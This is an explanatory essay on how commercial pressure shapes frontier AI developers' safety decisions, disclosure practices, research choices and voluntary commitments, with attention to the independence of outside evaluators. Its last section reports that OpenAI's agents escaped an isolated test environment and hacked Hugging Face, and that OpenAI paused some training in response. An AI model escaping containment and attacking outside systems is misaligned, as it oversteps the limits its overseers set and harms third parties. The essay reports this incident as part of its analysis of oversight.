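# Incentive conflicts between private AI developers and the public interest, and what they do to independent oversight

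## Why a developer's interests and the public's can diverge

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. These companies sell access to their models, and before each release they have to judge whether the new model is safe enough to sell. People who have no part in the sale also depend on that judgement, because a criminal could, for example, use the model to steal a hospital's records.

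Outside people and organisations check some of these judgements. Evaluators test a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. They include METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Auditors check a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. Evaluators do not need such a standard, so they can find dangers that no rule covers. Both need independence, which here means freedom to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without losing income or access.

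A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's private gain could bias a judgement that others rely on. Even people with the best intentions can have one, so showing that a developer has a conflict of interest does not show that it ever decided badly.

### How the conflict arises

Developers earn money by releasing models. Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator before selling shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*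 (2026). The 2026 figures should be treated as unaudited, because US rules require an audit of the annual figures in a prospectus but not of figures for part of a year. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, and as a private company it does not have to publish audited accounts.

Much of this income depends on new models. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But the company's bills fall due whether or not it has a new model to sell. The Tech Portal put its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The payments due within twelve months average $5.8 billion a month, slightly more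 than the $5.7 billion a month Anthropic took in over the third quarter. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, the company could survive a delay in releasing a new model, but it would lose the sales.

Some of the harm that a release may do falls on people who neither sell nor buy the product. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who took no part in a decision. The business scholar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that the prospectus presents lost jobs, rogue agents and catastrophe as costs that Anthropic itself might incur. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, so the omission is no sign of bad faith, but it does mean that a very long public account of an AI company's risks leaves out most of what other people stand to lose. Chakravorti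 and the charity Oxfam have built a register of AI harms that now has 103 entries. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material, neither of whom had bought anything. Cases like the Dutch one involve much simpler systems than frontier models, so they are evidence about who is harmed when AI fails, but not about how much harm a frontier model would do.

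The usual ways of making those who cause an accident bear its losses may fail if the accident is very large. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors such an accident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

Competition gives developers a reason not to delay a release, because a customer who wants the best coding model this month can buy it from a rival. Cheaper open models, which anyone may download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Yeni Şafak cited, so a one-month delay uses up about a quarter of that lead. Yeni Şafak also reported that Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Semafor's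 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of the company's executives had already given much the same reason for dropping a pledge to pause.

Competition also affects how much a company gains by paying for caution. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat safety as a public good, something people can benefit from without using it up and that nobody can be excluded from. A company that lowers the risk of catastrophe protects its rivals' customers as much as its own. It cannot charge most of the people who benefit, and each company can hope to benefit from the others' caution without paying for its own, which economists call free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues write only that markets "may" provide too little safety. That qualification is justified, because the argument gives a reason to expect a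 shortfall but no estimate of its size.

Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence, because it trained the model, ran the tests and keeps the logs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. An outsider who doubts such a call cannot repeat the work unless the company grants access. The developer's own knowledge also has gaps. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* includes Anthropic's acknowledgement that some abilities may come to light only after release. Nolan reported the company's warning that alignment (how well a model's aims match the intended ones) may be harder to measure in models that conceal their objectives. But buyers, courts and regulators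 generally know even less than the developer and learn it later.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company has a model ready for sale. One more month of testing and repair would cost the company $200 million and cut the chance that the model does $100 billion of harm to other people from 1% to 0.5%. Waiting would prevent $500 million of harm on average (0.5% of $100 billion), so anyone who counted everyone's losses would choose to wait.

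The company counts its own losses. Suppose that through lawsuits, fines and lost trade it would end up bearing 10% of the harm. The month then saves it $50 million and costs it $200 million, so it releases. It would wait only if

share of harm borne × fall in probability × size of harm > cost of delay

and with these numbers the share has to be more than 200/500, or 40%. Put in dollars, an accident would have to cost the company more than $40 billion. Below that line the company releases a model that, on everyone's accounts taken together, should have waited. Nobody in the story is reckless, and everybody agrees on the probabilities.

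The example leaves out the people who would have used the model during that month. If they would have gained $400 million from it beyond what they paid, waiting costs $600 million in all, and prompt release is better for the public as well. A company that cannot charge for all the benefits of its product may even release it too late. But some of the $200 million is no loss to society, because customers would spend it with a rival instead.

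Rivals also change how much a company can reduce the risk by waiting. Suppose a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, so that one company's wait lowers the overall chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.9%. The wait now saves only $100 million in expected harm, so even a company that counted all the harm as its own would release. Yet if both companies waited, the chance would fall to 0.5%, and the $500 million saved would exceed the $400 million they would lose between them. A company that cared this much would wait if it were sure its rival would too, since its own wait would then cut the chance from 0.9% to 0.5% and save $400 million, but it lacks that assurance. As the blogger thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's stated position is similar, in that the company accepts evaluators on its premises but will slow down only if the industry does.

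### The same sum applied to oversight

Assurance of that kind requires someone who can inspect both companies, and the same incentive problem applies to granting that access. Letting outsiders in takes staff time, risks leaking trade secrets and may delay a release, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that opening its records would cost a company $20 million and let evaluators find faults that would otherwise do $100 million of harm on average. A company that bears 10% of that harm would avoid only $10 million in losses by opening its records, so it keeps them closed.

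Unlike extra private testing, oversight can also harm a developer through its findings. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. An outsider's report of a specific fault would be more useful to a plaintiff. Courts and customers can act only on what they know, so disclosure tends to make the company bear a larger share of the harm.

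Secrecy can be worth a lot to a developer. The company in the release example bears 10% of the harm and releases at once. It has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. If open records raised its share to 50%, it would wait, as the public would wish, but its expected cost would rise to $450 million. That is $200 million for the delay plus $250 million for the remaining 0.5% chance of paying $50 billion. Because oversight would work, secrecy is worth $350 million to the company.

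A company has reason to invite outside evaluation, because a favorable report reassures customers and may calm a regulator. But this also gives it an incentive to choose an evaluator who is likely to write a favorable report, perhaps someone who depends on its fees, and to agree in advance that a bad report will stay private.

### The case that markets already reward safety

Many people in the industry think this account greatly understates how much carelessness harms a developer. The best way to judge each of their replies is to ask which number in the release example it would change.

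Damage to its reputation increases the share of the harm that a company bears. The company in the example waits if an accident would cost it more than $40 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, by The Tech Portal's count of all shares and share options, and $40 billion is less than 3% of that value. A company that caused $100 billion of damage seems very unlikely to lose less than $40 billion. On these numbers, a developer of Anthropic's size has enough reason to wait even without a regulator.

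However, delay also costs a larger developer more. The $200 million in the example is about 3.5% of one month's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and a late flagship model could cost far more than that. Reputational damage also spreads beyond the company that caused it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer's reputation therefore depends partly on its least careful rival, and its rivals bear part of the damage from its own mistakes.

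Liability could in principle raise the developer's share of the harm to 100%. The sums are already substantial. Anthropic's 2025 accounts included $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright suit by book authors, which was about a third of that year's revenue by Financial Express's figure. A coalition of advocacy groups is now suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The allegation is unproven and the suit may fail. Even a successful suit could not make a company pay more than it owns. If the harm were $1 trillion and the company could pay only $100 billion, its share would be limited to 10% whatever the court ordered.

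Legal pressure also acts most readily on harm the public can see, because a prosecutor has much less to go on when a fault appears only in a company's test logs. xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok in January 2026, amid an investigation by California's attorney general, but by then Grok had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on a public social network.

Business customers may matter more than courts. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and CNA counted nearly 12,000 organisations that each spend at least $100,000 a year with it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has argued that such customers want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, the month of testing improves the product, which offsets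 some of the $200 million cost of delay and may even produce a net gain. Blomquist and colleagues likewise observe that some safety measures also make models more capable.

Customers' willingness to pay for safety depends on who would be harmed. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay extra for the same model to refuse to help a stranger build a weapon. The economic argument that developers' interests diverge from the public's is about this second kind of harm, which falls mainly on people other than the customer.

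A developer that releases a model carelessly can lose staff even if no accident follows. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, with more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee. Many AI researchers chose their employer partly because they worry about the technology. If a careless release drove some of them out, the company would have to weigh that loss against the $200 million it gained. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wanting to keep its staff gives Anthropic a reason to *appear* to follow their values, and that it is unclear what the company would do when it mattered most. Employees have an advantage over customers and courts because they can see some of the evidence, but they also own shares, which gives them a financial reason to accept a hasty release.

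A company may also give weight to outsiders' losses because the people who run it want to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. The Tech Portal reports that its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and that a trust elects four of the seven directors. Outside investors therefore cannot vote through a hasty release. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Amodei said at the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In the example, a company that valued each dollar of other people's losses at a little over 40 cents would wait. But Delaware law, which governs the company, lets shareholders, and not the people harmed, sue to enforce the balance, so those in control decide how much weight to give outsiders' losses.

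The most ambitious reply is that commercial success reduces the danger. Research on the safety of frontier models requires frontier models, which cost billions, and sales pay for them. If a careful company slows down, a careless one may take its customers. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic's founders presented even the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks. If this reply is right, releasing a model can lower the overall chance of harm. Suppose a month's sales pay for research that later lowers the chance of the same $100 billion harm by 0.6 percentage points. Waiting lowers that chance by only half a point now and gives up the larger reduction later, so release is right even for someone who counts every loss. Whether real companies are in this position depends on how much of the extra revenue goes into safety work, how well that work succeeds, and what rivals would do in the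 meantime. The company knows far more than anyone else about the first two, and it has an interest in the answer.

So the market does pay for some safety, and for a very large company it may pay for a good deal. But reputation, lawsuits and customers' choices respond only to faults that come to light, and someone who trusts in those forces has as much reason to want outside checks as someone who does not. How much a check brings to light depends on its terms. Five questions, put to every case, draw them out:

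1. Who chooses the outsider? A company that can pick among evaluators can pass over the one most likely to find trouble.
2. Who pays? An outsider who hopes for more work from the same company has a conflict of interest of its own.
3. What can the outsider see? Access may stop at sending a model questions and reading the answers, or it may extend to internal records, staff and the workings of the model itself.
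4. What can the outsider publish, and who may cut or delay the text first? A finding that only the company reads leaves customers, courts and rivals knowing no more than before.
5. What follows a bad finding? If release goes ahead on the same day and at the same cost, the company's sum has not changed.

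## What company researchers study and what companies disclose

A frontier developer's researchers choose which dangers to study, and its managers decide which results to make public. Outside researchers have tried to measure the outcome by counting safety papers and by scoring what companies disclose about their products.

### Counting papers on safety

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team belongs to the AI Disclosures Project, which is funded by charitable foundations, and wants companies to give outside researchers more data.

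They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They then added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material. They kept the papers that mentioned words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", and had an OpenAI language model discard those that were not about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The model assigned each paper to one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, or risks after release.

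For most of their comparisons, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. About one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with one in eight of the universities'. The companies' papers also received more citations, an average of 78 compared with 22. The complaint against the companies is therefore about which dangers they study, since they do not neglect safety research overall.

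Most of the company researchers' safety work fell under alignment or testing and evaluation, and most of it dealt with models before release. Strauss and colleagues asked two AI models what share of the testing papers, from both companies and universities, dealt substantively with products in use. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified. Only four papers in the whole database examined moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful requests and answers.

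Company research differs most from university research on bias, meaning unjustified differences in how a model treats people, for example by race, sex or age, when it sorts job applicants or hospital patients. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' attention to bias had declined, and they write that only academic researchers now pursue it. Part of that decline may come from how the papers were classified, because each could go into only one category. A test of a model for racial bias might count as testing, and several papers on sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) did end up under alignment. Strauss and colleagues also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be fixed before release. Research with that approach could easily be filed under alignment too.

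Strauss and colleagues got the figures of 4% and 6% from a separate keyword search of all the papers on generative AI, not only those on safety, for eight areas in which mistakes have serious consequences or have already led to lawsuits. They found 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). The percentages in this table are shares of each group's whole output.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
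|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar effects | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies trail in medicine, misinformation and finance, and lead in accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. The accuracy and misinformation rows fit the economic argument about whose losses a developer counts, because a paying customer soon notices when a model breaks their code, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. Medicine and finance fit it less well, since hospitals and banks are customers. The numbers are also small, and the search relied on crude keyword matching. A paper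 on predicting share prices counts under finance if its abstract contains "financial", but a study of lonely people who grow attached to a chatbot does not count unless it uses a word such as "addictive".

### What the counts say about motive

Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study. Their counts are consistent with that but are weak evidence for it, because the gap between 4% and 6% amounts to about 26 papers over five years across five companies.

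Companies also do work that they never publish or publish only in forms the count leaves out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's risks and safety tests, although OpenAI's cards discuss persuasion. They also did not collect papers from Meta's website. Companies revise their models in response to users' complaints, and little of that work is likely to become a paper.

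The universities' 6% probably understates what disinterested researchers would study if they had the data. Companies hold the records of what users ask and how models answer, while academics mostly rely on press reports of incidents and a few old or heavily summarised collections of conversations. A university researcher would therefore struggle to find out whether a chatbot makes its users dependent. Some companies have published findings from their own records. Anthropic, for example, did so using Clio, a tool it built to summarise conversations while protecting users' privacy. However, Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio covered people using Anthropic's own app and not the businesses that build products on its models.

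They also name a cause besides money, which is that many people at these companies believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes that will study alignment before advertising, and might choose the same topics at a university or a charity. Paper counts cannot separate this belief from a commercial motive, especially as alignment research can also make a product more pleasant to use.

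The data end in March 2025, well before companies began selling the current generation of agents, so the percentages describe the industry as it was before then. They are also better evidence of what the public could learn than of the reasons for it. A company that studied medical errors thoroughly but kept the results private would have the same count as one that never studied them.

### Disputes over what employees may publish

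Research that a company tried to stop would be better evidence of motive. The best-known early case involves Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team at Google on the ethics of AI. She had helped to show that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 she and several colleagues, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They argued that such models absorb prejudice from the web text they learn from, use a great deal of energy and write so fluently that readers may think they understand what they write. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. She left the company that December.

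The two sides disagree about the reason for the order and about who ended her employment. Jeff Dean, then the head of AI research at Google, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. By his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her whom it had consulted about the paper, and Google refused them and accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had not resigned. She had offered to discuss a leaving date if the company refused her conditions, but Google cut off her access at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minorities. Some of her colleagues said that Google often approved papers at a day's notice.

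Both accounts agree that managers at a company with a commercial interest in language models told employees to withdraw a paper on their risks. Dean's reasons may have been sincere, since reviewers do reject papers for ignoring earlier work. The paper came out in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Google could not have prevented by itself because the lead author worked at a university.

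Tom Cunningham made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relayed a report by WIRED. At least one other member of the team also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, drawing on the same report, adds that OpenAI had allegedly become "more guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace.

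OpenAI responded that the team rigorously studies how people use AI and the benefits and disruption it may bring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading company deploying AI, also had to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions.

The accusation rests largely on anonymous sources speaking to one publication, and Gizmodo's account names no study that OpenAI held back. The reporting structure is easier to assess. Gizmodo reports that Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist, manages the research and answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control. So an economist who finds that AI is destroying jobs works two levels below the person in charge of the company's political standing. This is a conflict of interest even if Lehane never asks anyone to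 change the research.

Heavy review can also limit what researchers publish, even when nobody wants to hide anything. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024. He said the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up the team he led, AGI Readiness, which had included a group of economic researchers.

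Competition gives companies another reason to publish less. Strauss and colleagues found that published AI research declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024 at both companies and universities, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to keep an edge over rivals. A company with that policy may hold back a safety paper because it reveals how the model works, even if the findings reflect well on the company.

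### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Academics launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

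Each of the 100 indicators is a question on which a company earns one point or none. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and terms of release. The other 36 concern what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The team itself wrote reports for six important companies that did not, using public documents it searched with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

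Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI only one point on the first 28 indicators, for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI also said that it trained on public information, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers, but it earned no point for this because the scorers found the exact methods unclear. It also earned no point for the size of its training data, which required only a figure rounded to one digit.

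The scorers are independent of the companies in most of the ways that matter here, since they choose whom to score, take no payment from the companies, and publish even when a company refuses to take part. Wan and colleagues list their possible conflicts of interest, including that Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The scorers' weak point is access, because they can judge only what a company has published or agrees to tell them and have no power to check its statements against its internal records.

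### The results for 2025

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Slightly down | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
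| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba can be calculated from the averages and comparisons that Wan and colleagues give. In one passage they list Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only 46 and 31 fit their overall average of 40.69.

A high score does not mean that a model is safe. Disclosing how much water was used in training counts as much as disclosing whether the company tested for dangers before release, and a company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks a figure or that a contract forbids sharing it. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could reveal facts that the team could not find. Anthropic might therefore have scored higher if it had written its own report.

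The three leaders and Amazon sell mainly to other businesses. They averaged 68, while companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know about the model's data and safety tests. This supports the argument that customers can make a developer more careful, at least about harm that would fall on the customers. But Amazon scored only 39, so selling mainly to businesses doesn't guarantee a high score.

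Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five received between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that these companies coordinate their disclosures, and think each wants to avoid an embarrassing rank but sees little to gain from a high one.

### Whether companies have become more secretive

The average score on the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators as they were, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with a stricter standard. For instance, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

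The set of companies scored also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. Among the companies scored in both years, excluding AI21 Labs, the average fell from about 53 to 47, a drop that reflects changes in both the companies' behaviour and the test. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which would tend to lower their scores. Mistral's main model was also no longer one that anyone could download.

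Companies' answers to individual questions give firmer evidence, because those questions changed little. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of request the model should refuse, but Meta published neither a technical report nor such a list for Llama 4.

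The number of developers submitting reports also fell, from 14 of the 19 approached for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) to 7 of 23 a year later. One company that declined said this sort of transparency did not suit a business selling to other firms, although the top-scoring company also sells to other firms. The evidence supports a real decline in transparency at several large developers, but a much smaller one than the averages suggest.

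### What companies withhold, and their reasons

Companies reveal least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points on questions about the data's size, its contents and who may inspect it, compared with 25% on how people use their models and 26% on computing power. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing important about the environmental impact of training, and only IBM and Writer said what their models cost to build.

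Companies disclose less about their models' dangers than about their abilities. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only three showed whether their safeguards work. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so readers cannot tell how accurately the published results measure ability.

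Most of the reasons companies give are commercial. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help rivals work out its methods. This argument has some merit. IBM answered every question about inputs, but its model cost only about $10 million to build, and the companies that probably use the most computing power disclose the least about it. Copying a frontier developer's methods is likely to be worth far more to a competitor than copying IBM's.

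Most of the legal reasons for not disclosing come from outside observers, since a company is unlikely to admit that it fears being found out. Authors and publishers are suing developers for training on their work, and a list of sources would help their cases. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz indicates how much such a case can cost. Wan and colleagues add that publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits from people harmed by them, while publishing its abilities helps to sell it. Strauss and colleagues make the same point about usage records, which might reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation.

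Security is the hardest reason for an outsider to judge. Google warned that details of training data could help someone poison it (plant material that makes the model misbehave), and that exact technical figures could help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Some of these secrets deserve protection. But eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, did describe how they guard their models against theft, which might seem the most sensitive subject. Wan and colleagues think that a description at the level of detail they ask for does little or no harm to security. A company that cites security should therefore be able to say which details would help an attacker and publish the rest.

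Companies can share facts in confidence even when trade secrets or security are reasons to keep them from the public. Strauss and colleagues propose a scheme for sharing records of how people use AI. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. At present, even the evaluators who test models before release often see much less than the scheme would allow. Companies would still have reason to fear lawsuits, because a court could order them or their auditors to hand over what they had found. Strauss and colleagues therefore want legal protection for companies that share their records, like the protection American banks have when they report suspicious payments. This protection would have to be narrow, or it would also shield companies from liability for the harm they had disclosed.

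## Safety commitments under competition at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer that keeps its test results private can still promise in advance what it will do if the results are bad. Anthropic made the best-known such promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. In February 2026 it made the promise depend on what its competitors do. Yet later that year Anthropic and OpenAI each halted some of their work, to their own disadvantage, while rivals continued.

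### Anthropic's pause commitment before and after February 2026

Under the original policy, Anthropic set stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities and arranged them in AI Safety Levels. In a passage that PC Gamer quoted, the company said it would have to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels but kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It later described that commitment as applying whether or not other developers did the same.

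Under an appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that its own risks are contained, and Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

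These conditions do not cover a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic may still choose to wait in such a race, but it has not promised to. The bar for "highly capable" is also high, since a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets that bar, and concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which situation it is in.

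In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

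The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the earlier versions with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. But he objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He also complains that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

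This objection is strong because the new policy may be harder for an outsider to check. Under the old policy, an outsider with access could check whether Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Under the new one, compliance may depend on whether Anthropic sincerely believes that its lead is significant, and the company gives no figure for how long a significant lead is. But a pledge that a company would drop under pressure protects nobody, and Anthropic was at least open about the new policy's limits.

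Anthropic can also change the policy again. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. By 8 July 2026 the company had issued four further versions, the latest numbered 3.4. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken the policy, and version 3.4 still has the appendix on competitors, but anyone relying on a particular promise has to check whether the current version still includes it.

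### Why stopping alone is costly

The further ahead a company is, the more the public gains if that company alone pauses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its new model safe. If only the developer pauses, nobody can use such a model for two months. Then the rival releases its version, with whatever safeguards it has, and customers use that for the remaining four. The developer loses six months of sales, and the public gets two months of protection. If the rival had also paused, the public would have been protected for all six months.

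This is the best argument for tying a delay to a lead, since without one a lone pause protects the public very little.

But even a two-month pause may be useful, because software makers could use the time to repair flaws that the new model would find. A pause may also embarrass a rival into stopping, or persuade a government to act. Anthropic's condition works badly if every company adopts it. Suppose three companies are equally advanced, and each promises to delay only if it is well ahead or the other two are safe. None is well ahead, and none can be sure the others are safe, so all three continue without breaking their promises.

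They lack assurance about each other, as in the release example. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by shutting down work in its research systems that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored it piece by piece. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest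 planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI told the public about the two-week pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense.

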